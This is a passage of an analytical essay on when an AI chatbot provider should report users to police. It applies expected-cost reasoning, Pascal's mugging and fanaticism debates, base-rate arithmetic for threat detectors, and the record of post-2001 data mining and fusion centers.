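Investigators can't limit themselves to real plotters unless they already know who the plotters are. Paul Rosenzweig made a version of this point in Cato Unbound's *The Precautionary Principle* (2010), replying to a critic who complained that surveillance orders far outnumbered any plausible count of terrorist supporters. Rosenzweig asked in what world the two numbers would be equal. The fears of 2001 also had a basis in fact. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Mowatt-Larssen, who led the American government's inquiry into al-Qaeda's efforts to acquire such weapons, lists several groups that actively sought them. Suskind himself reports that an al-Qaeda cell came within weeks of releasing poison gas in the New York subway.

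Defenders can also point out that a massacre is irreversible, whereas the police can apologise to a man they visited by mistake. Sunstein takes irreversibility seriously in his book *Worst-Case Scenarios*. City Journal's review of the book contrasts a collapsed bridge, which engineers can replace, with a city destroyed by a nuclear attack. *B* already includes the deaths, so they shouldn't be counted again, but irreversibility adds a reason not to wait. If the concert is tonight, a reviewer who spends two days checking may find out the truth too late to use it. That strengthens the case for acting early on thin evidence and weakens the case for a second look when the attack could come first.

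A harder problem for the expected-cost rule is that the probability may be unknown. "One in a hundred" can be a measured frequency or a number that a nervous reviewer made up. If she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 1.9 percent, she can use the average, 1 percent, and the rule works as before. But she may have no grounds for any range. According to City Journal, Sunstein accepts that acting against the worst case can then make sense, so long as one remembers that the action could make things even worse.

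Sunstein's exception fits attacks with engineered viruses much better than it fits shootings. OpenAI could learn from its past referrals roughly how often a particular pattern of messages leads to a real shooting plot, but nobody has a comparable record for virus attacks. The possible death toll of a virus attack also raises the separate problem of harms too large for ordinary expected-value calculations.

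For the worst scenarios, Sunstein's 2016 article allows some use of *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied strictly to referrals, the rule oddly gives no reason to report anyone. In the example, a report fails to stop the attack three times out of four, so the worst outcome is a massacre whether or not the provider reports. Sunstein's version is looser, since it also favours reducing the risk of the worst outcome. But a provider that asks how much a report reduces the risk is estimating probabilities again, and it has to weigh that reduction against the harm reporting does.

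Sunstein himself defends a kind of precaution in favour of liberty. In a passage from his book *Laws of Fear*, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day…* (2020), he argues that sensible governments "overprotect" liberties because officials are unlikely to strike the right balance case by case. A fixed rule is a reasonable second best. For the same reason, a provider that distrusts its reviewers' judgement in the week after a massacre might set its threshold somewhat above the formula's and keep it there.

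### Which of Cheney's claims survives

A one-percent chance of catastrophe can be enough to act on, but only if the response would do an innocent person less than a ninety-ninth of the harm it would avert, and no milder response would do better. Some reports to the police will meet these conditions, most plausibly when the feared attack is very large or very close. Reporting the concert-hall user over three questions would meet them only on favourable guesses about police time and the harm of a false report, and even then a second look should come first unless there is no time for one.

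The claim about how strongly to act is wrong. In the worked example, if the plot were certain, any response that did less than two lives' worth of harm would be worthwhile. At one percent, the limit on the harm to each innocent person is about a fiftieth of a life, roughly a hundred times lower. Irreversibility and unknown probabilities can justify acting sooner or raising the estimate somewhat, but neither is enough to offset a factor of a hundred. A provider that refers someone on a one-percent suspicion should therefore give the police its estimate along with his name, so that officers deciding between a phone call and a raid don't mistake the referral for a finding that he is dangerous.

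## What if the possible harm is enormous and its probability tiny?

A user who has never written anything worrying tells a chatbot that he has made a virus that will kill eight million people. He gives no details. The expected-cost rule compares the harm a report averts with the harm it does to an innocent person. Following it would mean reporting him on almost no evidence, because the claimed death toll is so large.

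The concert-hall example assumed that a report stops a real attack one time in four and that a false report does as much harm as a fiftieth of a death. If we keep these assumptions, the reporting threshold depends only on the number of deaths the attack would cause.

| Deaths if the attack happens | Reporting threshold |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 1 in 100 |
| 8,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 8 million | about 1 in 100 million |
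| 8 billion | about 1 in 100 billion |

The user can move down a row by adding three zeros to the number of people he threatens. Unless the larger number makes his story a thousand times less believable, it strengthens the case for reporting him, even though the company has learned nothing new about him. In the last row he threatens everyone alive, and hardly any reviewer could honestly claim to be certain enough that he was lying to justify not reporting him.

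### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the puzzle in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27 and 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3, which has one arrow fewer than the stranger's number, is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion layers high.

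Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that judged claims by a formal version of Occam's razor, in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Magic powers take a long program to describe, so the stranger's story starts with a tiny probability. But adding an arrow to the number of victims barely lengthens the program, so the number grows enormously while the probability hardly falls. A person would dismiss the threat, but an AI that multiplied the probability by the number of victims would pay, and might neglect everything else on Earth to deal with such threats. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory answer.

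Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the problem as a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay the contents of Pascal's wallet many times over if Pascal hands it to him. Pascal replies that he might give a tenfold repayment a one in 1,000 chance, but that a two-thousandfold one is much less likely. The mugger then claims magic powers and gets Pascal to put the chance that he would keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. He promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplied by that probability, the promise is worth 100 days, and the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands it over.

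Pascal's mistake, if he made one, was to agree to a probability before hearing how much the mugger would promise. He had earlier insisted that larger promises were harder to believe, and Baumann (2009) remarks in *counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object. A reviewer would make the same mistake if she put the chance that a user was telling the truth at one in a million before checking how many people he claimed he could kill.

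A real threat differs from Yudkowsky's because its death toll is limited to the about eight billion people alive. That limit disappears if future generations also count. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, cites Bostrom's suggestion that humanity could thrive for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percent might then matter a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future rather than to magic. A user who says his virus will end humanity could make the same kind of argument.

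### The devil's tickets

The rule could be changed to avoid these results, but every change has drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works 99.9 percent of the time. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability reduced by another 0.1 percent, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

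Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has an implication that is hard to believe. A *reckless* theory implies that we should give up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. A *timid* theory implies that we should sometimes reject a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes. A theory can avoid both implications only by denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

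Anyone who is reckless about finite goods must also, on very weak assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good for certain. The usual reason for timidity is that value has a ceiling. But then the value of saving someone today could, strangely, depend on how well things went long ago in distant galaxies, because they might already have brought the total near the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is even less plausible when applied to harms. A timid company would sometimes leave a far deadlier threat in place to avoid a very slightly higher chance of a minor one.

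A real attack, though, can't kill more people than there are, which limits how many steps the devil can take. If each step multiplies the deaths by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1 percent, nine steps take an attack from eight deaths to eight billion, and the probability is still above 99 percent. To reach one in ten million in nine steps, the devil would have to cut the probability to about a sixth each time. Ten times the deaths at a sixth of the probability still means more deaths on average, but it isn't obviously worse, so the argument for recklessness is much weaker here.

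### In favour of the long shot

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Choosing the research goes against his own intuition, but he argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million.

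Wilkinson also thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse results. Suppose that at some very low probability no prize, however large, is better than saving one life for certain. He shows that we must then accept one of two odd conclusions. Either multiplying everything at stake in two gambles by the same number could change which is better, or there are two almost identical probabilities such that even an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, similarly finds that rejecting fanaticism completely conflicts with three very plausible principles, one of which is that any outcome could be better or worse than it is.

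Kowalczyk's argument is the closest to a police report, because it concerns rescues. A boat captain can go to a small island with one inhabitant, which he is certain to reach, or try for a large island with four, which he has a one in three chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each person then has a 3 in 15 chance of rescue if the captain goes to the small island and a 4 in 15 chance if he tries for the large one, so all five should want him to try for the large one. It shouldn't matter who lives where, so the large island is still the better choice when he does know. The same reasoning holds however small the chance of reaching the large island, if enough people live there.

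If a tiny chance of saving millions of lives can be better than saving one life for certain, it can also be better than sparing an innocent man a visit from detectives. But Kowalczyk's conclusion is about which option is better, not what anyone ought to do. A reader can accept it and still believe that a company has no right to hand over a stranger's messages at odds of ten million to one.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

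An obvious alternative is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714, and Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends it however high the stakes. One of his reasons is that people live only once, so they can't repeat a gamble often enough to expect a win. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Smith argued that nobody can calculate with unlimited precision, so a workable rule must let people ignore probabilities close enough to zero. Wilkinson replies that the cut-off would need the same tolerance. If people may ignore chances slightly above it, they may also ignore chances slightly above those, and eventually they may ignore chances of any size.

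Beckstead and Thomas test the idea of ignoring very small probabilities with a cut-off of 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. Someone following this rule would ignore a long shot just below the cut-off but might still have to give up any certain good for one at 0.000011, which is hardly more sensible. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set a cut-off that excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else.

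The answer can also depend on how one divides up the possibilities, a problem that Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers inescapable. Suppose a company ignores any threat with a probability below one in a million, and a user has a one-in-500,000 chance of attacking a station this week. By that rule, the company should take him seriously. But if it considers each day separately, the chance is one in 3.5 million every day, and the company would ignore him all week.

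Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that people who ignore small probabilities can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable to them but together leave them worse off. According to Cibinel (2023), any precise version of ignoring small probabilities, even one whose cut-off varies with the context, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

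These objections are serious for a theory of rational choice but matter less for a working procedure. A voting age also treats two almost identical people differently, and few want to abolish it. Justifying a particular number is harder. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as the odds in a fair lottery, from low degrees of belief that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. The reviewer's figure for the virus claim is a degree of belief. She probably couldn't tell one in ten million from one in ten billion, so rounding her figure down is easier to defend than rounding down the odds on a lottery ticket.

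### Doubting the numbers

One can also keep the expected-cost rule but question the numbers that go into it. Anyone can type "eight million" instead of "eight", but killing eight million people would take rare skill, materials and luck. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", under which the probability that someone can affect a given large number of people falls in proportion to that number. If that is right, extra zeros in the user's message do not change the expected number of deaths. But a company that dismissed every huge claim would also dismiss the rare true one. Yudkowsky objected, according to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, that the penalty might also apply to claims that are probable enough to take seriously.

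Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a more general argument in his 2011 post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. A rough estimate that comes out astonishingly high probably contains a large error. One should therefore pull it back towards what is normal for such cases, and pull harder the rougher it is. In the simplest version,

$$\text{adjusted} = \text{normal} + \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(\text{estimate} - \text{normal})$$

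where *s* is how much the true values usually vary from case to case and *e* is the typical error in the estimate.

Suppose that reporting someone over a single message saves 0.01 of a life on average, and that this benefit typically varies by 0.1 of a life. A reviewer thinks the virus claim has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. With two million lives at stake, she estimates that a report would save 200 lives on average, but she could easily be wrong by 200. Her estimate gets a weight of about one in four million, so the adjusted benefit is barely above 0.01 of a life, which is less than the harm of a false report, 0.02 of a life. If she had estimated a benefit of one life with an error of only 0.1, the adjusted benefit would be about half a life and the report would be worthwhile.

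The adjustment is this drastic because the formula assumes bell-shaped distributions, in which a benefit of hundreds of lives is practically impossible. Deaths from epidemics and wars don't follow that pattern, because a few events cause a large share of them. A more realistic distribution would still lower the reviewer's estimate, but perhaps not below the harm a false report would do.

Even a good estimate can be too imprecise to settle a decision. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the expert could be wrong by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the donation saves between 0.25 and 2.25 lives on average, so the donor can't tell whether it is better than saving one person for certain. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for such errors before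 he meets another mugger.

Anyone who counts a tiny chance of disaster as a reason to report must also count the tiny chance that reporting causes one. Armed officers looking for a virus might start a deadly panic, or a false alarm might worsen a crisis between two countries. In the virus example, a report would stop a real attack only one time in four. If the report also had a very small chance of causing an equally large disaster, the company should report the man only if the chance that he is telling the truth is greater than 1 in 100 million plus four times the chance of causing that disaster. The two dangers don't necessarily cancel out. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted, people keep their word more often than chance would dictate, so a threat is at least weak evidence of danger. But a reviewer can't measure either the chance that the threat is real or the chance that reporting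 it would cause a disaster.

A company that always responds to large claims may also receive more of them. Another commenter complained that anyone could then control him by making "a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers". The LessWrong post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a person can defeat the version of the problem that involves a threat by committing in advance to ignore all blackmail. An AI company can't adopt that policy, because some people who threaten attacks mean it. Most users don't want a police visit, so a referral rewards only those who want attention, want to waste police time or are deceiving the company. But even a few such people could matter. If one claim in a million is true and pranksters increase the total number of claims tenfold, only one in ten million will be true.

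### One percent and one in ten million

A 1 percent probability is too high to count as Pascalian. In late 2026, OpenAI was making referrals at a rate of more than 800 a year. If each had a 1 percent chance of concerning a real plot, they would include about eight real plots a year. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance, they would include about one every 12,500 years.

Wilkinson himself calls 1 percent "not so low". He cites research in which subjects refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and he thinks ignoring such a risk is clearly foolish. There is no exact point at which a probability becomes Pascalian, and its size isn't the only thing that matters. Voting in a national election, for example, can be sensible even though a single vote has a tiny chance of deciding the result.

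A single alarming chat about an ordinary attack usually puts the probability of a real plot well above the Pascalian range. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning a shooting, and a certain message is 100 times as likely to come from a plotter as from anyone else. The chance that its author is a plotter is then about 1 in 1,000. A second, independent piece of evidence that is 10 times as likely if the author is a plotter would raise the chance to about 1 percent.

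For the virus claim, suppose that one user in a billion has such a weapon, and that such a user is again 100 times as likely as anyone else to send a message like his. That ratio is generous, since most would presumably keep quiet. The chance that he is telling the truth is then one in ten million. This is ten times the threshold in the table, so reporting him is still the better choice under the expected-cost rule. But nobody can measure the base rate, and if it is one in a hundred billion, the chance falls to one in a billion and leaving him alone becomes the better choice.

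Better evidence could justify a report. Suppose he also described a workable laboratory method, and that people who really had the weapon were 10,000 times as likely to describe one as people who claimed it falsely. The chance that he had the weapon would rise to about 1 in 1,000, and with millions of lives at stake, few people would call a report fanatical. An employee may be able to check for such details in a few minutes, so his claim gives her good reason to read the rest of the conversation, even if it isn't yet a reason to call the police.

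### One rule for many conversations

Monton's point that people live only once has less force for a company whose rule covers many conversations. As the number of independent gambles grows, their average result gets closer to the expected value. Wilkinson uses this to defend long shots in ethics, because the state of the world depends on countless decisions by many people. If a user has a 1 percent chance of being a plotter, reporting that user will probably achieve nothing. But if the rule covers 1,000 such users, the company will almost certainly report at least one plotter, and on average it will report ten, along with about 990 innocent people. Both the benefit and the harm are predictable, so the company can't dismiss either as luck.

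Ignoring small risks one conversation at a time can also be a mistake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, because the small risk on each journey adds up over a lifetime, but denies that this justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge gain. If a company rounded a one-in-ten-million chance down to zero in each of 100 million chats, it would overlook about ten real plots. Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* observes that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different result from ignoring them for a whole population. A company that wants a cut-off should therefore apply it to the rule as a whole rather than to each chat.

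How much repetition helps depends on how many conversations fit the rule, not on how many the company handles. If 1,000 users a year claim without any detail to have a weapon that could kill millions, and each claim has a one-in-ten-million chance of being true, reporting them all would find a real weapon about once in 10,000 years, so it would still be a gamble. An attack that would kill everyone could happen only once, so it can't average out.

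Reviewing many cases does not correct a bad estimate. Errors average out only if reviewers guess too high in some cases and too low in others. Suppose reviewers put the chance that a certain kind of chat comes from a plotter at 1 percent, when the truth is 1 in 100,000. If the company reported 100,000 such chats, it would expect to catch about a thousand plotters, but it would catch about one and report some 99,999 innocent people.

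## How many false reports would a low threshold produce?

With a reporting threshold of one percent, a provider should make at most ninety-nine false reports for every correct one. If a thousand of its users were planning attacks and it reported them all, it would report no more than 99,000 innocent people. That limit holds only if one in a hundred of the users whom reviewers put at one percent is actually planning an attack. Real plots are so rare that reviewers could easily overestimate the chance by a factor of ten or more, and false reports could then far exceed the limit.

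### A thousand plotters among 1.2 billion users

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 1,000 of whom discuss a real plot with it in a year. Its detector flags 99 percent of the plotters and 0.1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are all illustrative. OpenAI's account of its procedure gives no error rates.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
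| Innocent users | about 1.2 million | about 1,198.8 million | about 1,200 million |

Roughly one flagged user in 1,200 is a plotter, a precision of about 0.08 percent. The detector is rarely wrong about any one user, but it screens 1.2 billion users, so even a very low error rate produces many false flags.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 1.2 billion people, that would be 1.8 million in a week. This suggests that a detector that flags only one innocent user in a thousand over a year is quite selective, although the estimate doesn't measure violence towards others.

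To reach a precision of 1 percent, the detector could flag at most about 98,000 innocent users, a false-positive rate of about 0.008 percent. To reach 50 percent, it could flag at most 990, or less than one in a million. Catching more plotters would hardly improve precision, since a detector that caught every plotter would find only ten more.

In computer security, too, a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because break-ins are rare. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, twenty of them from break-ins. If an alarm system catches every break-in and goes off for one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of break-ins, that share falls to 58 percent. But if it goes off for one harmless record in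 1,000, only about 2 percent of its alarms are real, even if it catches every break-in.

### Evidence that is 12,000 times likelier

The odds that a randomly chosen user is a plotter are 1 to 1,199,999. A probability of one percent means odds of 1 to 99. To get from one to the other, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of

$$\frac{1/99}{1/1{,}199{,}999} \approx 12{,}000$$

The evidence must be about 12,000 times more likely to appear if a user is a plotter than if they aren't. A flag from the detector is only 990 times more likely, which is about a twelfth of the required ratio.

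A reviewer who reads three alarming questions and estimates a one percent chance of a plot is probably guessing too high. To justify that figure for the man with the concert-hall questions, each of his three questions would have to be about 23 times as likely to come from a plotter as from someone else, even if the questions were independent, which they aren't. If each were ten times as likely, the probability that he is a plotter would be only about one in 1,200.

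### The argument over data mining

After 2001, this arithmetic became a standard objection to data mining for terrorists, the practice of searching large databases for patterns that might reveal a plot. In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (Schneier on Security, 2006), the security specialist Bruce Schneier imagined a system that checks a trillion emails, phone calls, purchases and other events a year to find ten plots. If it wrongly flags one harmless event in a hundred, it produces 27 million false alarms a day, or a billion for every real plot. If it wrongly flags one in a million, it still produces about 2,750 a day.

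Schneier accepted that data mining works for credit-card fraud. By his figures, thieves used about 10 million of the 900 million cards in the United States each year. If the chatbot's detector screened those cards, about 92 percent of its alarms would be correct, because fraud is some 13,000 times as common as plots are in the example. A false alarm about a card also leads to nothing worse than a phone call.

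A reader objected that Schneier had counted cards for fraud but events for terrorism. The choice matters because the chatbot's detector would flag about 14 million innocent people a year, instead of 1.2 million, if it checked every user once a month and its errors were independent. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, found a similar assumption in a letter to Congress from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and thought it could have inflated the number of errors up to tenfold. A horror writer who sets off the detector in January will probably set it off again in February, so the number of innocent people flagged would be between 1.2 and 14 million.

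Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, also argued that there are too few terrorist attacks to train a detector on. Companies train fraud detectors on many thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist incidents happen only once or twice every few years, and each differs from the last. Searching for unusual behaviour instead would not narrow the field much, because almost everyone is unusual in some way. Jonas and Harper would rather start from known suspects. American officials already suspected two of the 11 September hijackers, and one was listed in the San Diego phone book. Likewise, a provider that is warned about a particular user by his sister starts with much better odds than one in 1.2 million.

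The American National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) similarly concluded that even well-managed programmes would probably produce significant rates of false positives, especially if highly automated. According to a passage quoted second-hand in The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report* (2008), the council's committee thought automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The committee didn't reject every use of personal data, but it wanted strict limits and independent oversight. It accepted that investigators looking for terrorists would inevitably draw attention to innocent people.

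Defenders of data mining thought such critics gave up too early. *Can Total Information Awareness work* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2002) defended the Pentagon's best-known data-mining programme by arguing that suspicious patterns stand out from the noise when there is enough history and repetition. In the chatbot example, just over four independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would give a one percent probability that a user is a real threat, and just over six would give 50 percent. But a hundred more messages about the same thriller would add almost nothing, because they would not be independent evidence.

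The two sides can read the same result differently. Soon after 11 September, Hank Asher, owner of the data company Seisint, had his software search for people in America with features he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. According to Jonas and Harper, he ended up with 1,200 names, five of them hijackers. They consider this a failure, since more than 99 percent of the list was wrong. Yet with nineteen hijackers in a population of about 300 million, a hijacker was some 66,000 times more likely than anyone else to be on the list, which is more than the 12,000 the chatbot needs. However, Asher had a huge advantage because he already knew what kind of people had carried out the attack.

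Some critics also set the bar for precision too high. Schneier on Security's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) includes a calculation in which a system catches 90 percent of terrorists and misidentifies one innocent person in 100,000. The system is judged useless because its precision, 23 percent, is worse than a coin toss. But a list on which nearly one person in four was planning an attack would be very useful to a detective. A precision of 23 percent also exceeds the highest reporting threshold in the earlier table, which was 20 percent and assumed that a false report does as much harm as half a death.

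### Adding human reviewers

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, gave the main reply to Jonas and Harper. He told a Senate committee that the critics wrongly assumed a single test, applied once, with unacceptable consequences for everyone it picked out. He didn't dispute the arithmetic, and by his own figures a 99.9 percent accurate test on 300 million Americans would pick out about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But an investigator can start with a test that takes little effort and keep the more demanding ones for the people who remain, much as doctors screen for a disease before they diagnose it.

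A provider can have human reviewers check each flag, though this is expensive. Suppose reviewers keep 95 percent of the 990 correct flags and dismiss 99.9 percent of the false ones. About 940 plotters and 1,200 innocent users would remain flagged, so the share of flags that are correct would rise from 0.08 percent to about 44 percent. The provider would make around 2,140 reports a year, more than twice OpenAI's recent pace.

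At ten minutes per flag, reviewing would take 200,000 hours a year, or about 110 people working full time. A company with over a billion users can afford that. It could also save time by waiting for a second flag before opening some cases, though a plotter might act before then. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for computer alarms, as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

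The reviewers' accuracy is a bigger problem than their cost. Each reviewer would read about 10,800 flags a year, of which nine would be correct and more than 99.9 percent false. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer-security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. The reviewers may stay more alert than an engineer with other duties, because reading flags is their whole job. If they grew careless and kept only 60 percent of the correct flags, they would dismiss 396 plotters whose messages they had read.

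The 44 percent figure also depends on reviewers not making the same mistakes as the detector. If a reviewer relies on the same signs, such as questions about weapons and crowds, she will probably also mistake the innocent users it flagged for plotters.

| Share of false flags that reviewers dismiss | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,200 | 44% |
| 99% | 12,000 | 7% |
| 90% | 120,000 | 0.8% |

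A small share of hard cases can produce most of the false reports. Suppose that 1 percent of the false flags, or 12,000 people, are writers and role-players whose chats would worry almost anyone, and that reviewers clear only half of them. Even if reviewers dismiss 99.9 percent of the other false flags, about 7,200 false reports will remain, and precision will be about 12 percent. Reviewers therefore need information that the detector didn't use, and a second AI model trained on the same examples would be a poor substitute for human reviewers.

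In *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* (2009), the computer scientist Ted Senator likewise recommends layers of defence whose errors are unrelated. He describes two independent tests, 99 and 99.9 percent accurate, for a population of 300 million with 3,000 terrorists. If investigators first narrowed the search to a high-risk 5 percent of the population whose members were ten times as likely to be terrorists, together the tests would wrongly flag about 150 innocent people, but the group would contain at most half the terrorists. Senator expects investigators to find others by following the links from those they catch.

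In a simulation, Jensen and colleagues also greatly reduced false positives, largely by using links between people. They put the simulated terrorists in small cells, scored everyone, and then averaged each person's score with those of his contacts. But they acknowledged that their method would have almost no advantage against people acting alone. Members of an innocent group could also share whatever caused the errors in the first test, in which case averaging would make them all look guilty.

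A man who plans a shooting alone with a chatbot may have no accomplices to find. Senator himself agrees with Jonas and Harper that predictive data mining is unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population, which is how a provider would use its detector. But people sometimes tell a chatbot what they intend to do, and that can be far stronger evidence than an odd pattern in the phone records or purchases a government might search.

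### The weakest report and the average one

A detector usually gives each user a score, and the provider sets the cut-off for flagging. Lowering the cut-off catches more plotters but flags more innocent people. In one of Jensen and colleagues' simulations, the scores followed bell curves and terrorists scored 1.5 standard deviations higher than others on average. With that detector, a cut-off that wrongly flagged one innocent user in 1,000 would catch only about 6 percent of plotters. To catch 99 percent of them, the provider would have to flag about 80 percent of everyone else. The detector in the chatbot example is far more accurate than this one.

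The reporting threshold works the same way. It sets the minimum probability for a provider's reports, and individual reports can be well above that minimum. Suppose the 2,140 reports fall into three groups.

| Strength of the evidence | Plotters | Innocent users | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 100 | 89% |
| Moderate | 130 | 200 | 39% |
| Weak | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| All reports | 940 | 1,200 | 44% |

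A provider with a one-percent threshold would make all these reports and could truthfully say that 44 percent of them concerned real plots. But three-quarters of the innocent people it reported would be in the weak group. If it didn't report that group, it would miss ten plotters and spare 900 innocent people, and the share of its reports that concerned real plots would rise to about 76 percent.

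To decide whether the threshold is too low, the provider has to look at the weak group separately. Suppose, as before, that reporting a plotter saves two lives on average. If a false report does as much harm as a tenth of a death, the 2,140 reports together save 1,880 lives and do harm equal to 120 deaths. But the reports in the weak group save only 20 lives and do harm equal to 90 deaths, so the provider should stop making them. If a false report does only a fiftieth of a death's worth of harm, the weak group's reports do harm equal to 18 deaths and are just worth making. OpenAI could therefore publish an impressive average for its referrals and still have set its threshold too low, so outsiders would need the results for the weakest cases to judge it.

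If fewer than 1 percent of a provider's reports concern real plots, at least some of those reports must have had less than a 1 percent chance of being right, even if the reviewers believed otherwise.

### If there are ten times as many plotters, or a tenth

Nobody knows how many people discuss real plots with a chatbot, and the results depend heavily on that number. In the next table, only the number of plotters changes, and the error rates of the detector and the reviewers stay the same.

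| Plotters among 1.2 billion users | Likelihood ratio needed for 1% | Precision of flags | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 120,000 | 0.008% | 7% |
| 1,000 | about 12,000 | 0.08% | 44% |
| 10,000 | about 1,200 | 0.8% | 89% |

The provider makes about 1,200 false reports in every row because almost everyone it screens is innocent. It also reports about 94 plotters in the first row and 9,400 in the last.

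The provider could not tell from the number of flags which row it was in. A hundredfold increase in plotters raises the number of flags by less than 1 percent, from about 1.2 million to 1.21 million. The number of reports left after review rises about eightfold, from about 1,300 to 10,600, but careless reviewers could cause the same increase. To identify the cause, the provider would need the police to share what they learned about the people it reported.

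## What have other low-threshold reporting systems achieved?

Police officers, teachers and banks have been reporting people on weak suspicion for years. Where usable figures exist, roughly 4 to 18 percent of their reports lead to further action, such as an investigation or an offer of help. Hardly anyone counts how many reports concerned a real danger, so an AI provider can't use these figures to estimate its own precision. It can learn more from how recipients handle the reports.

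### Police reports and fusion centers

The Nationwide SAR Initiative is an American programme for sharing suspicious activity reports (SARs) about possible terrorism. Police officers write many of them, often after a call from the public. The behaviour they describe can be legal, but it must be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or some other crime. The programme's list of such behaviours includes asking about a building's security in more detail than ordinary curiosity would explain. The concert-hall user might meet the standard for a report if he asked a guard about the locks on the emergency exits.

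The evidence that the programme works is poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2013 that officials could count the reports but had no measure of their effect.

Many of the reports pass through fusion centers, state and local offices where police forces and other agencies pool information about threats. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined more than 600 unclassified reports from these centers and found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot. According to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*, one center had written about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Estimates of federal spending on the centers ranged from under $300 million to $1.4 billion.

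The Department of Homeland Security called the subcommittee's report outdated and inaccurate, and said it ignored the help local governments got from working with federal intelligence officials. The full Senate committee also rejected its subcommittee's findings and credited the centers with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*. Both sides could be right, because a fusion center can help detectives with a case that began elsewhere, for instance by looking up an address, even if its own reports have never started one. But an AI provider's referral is usually meant to start a case, and the subcommittee found no sign that the centers' reports had started any case about a terrorist plot.

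### FBI assessments

A tip that reaches the FBI may lead to an assessment, the bureau's lowest level of inquiry. Agents need an authorised purpose to open one, but they don't need particular facts that point to a crime. They can search records, question people, use informants and follow someone in public. In most assessments they can also get a subpoena to learn who holds an email account. So a referral about three questions could be enough for agents to start looking into the concert-hall user.

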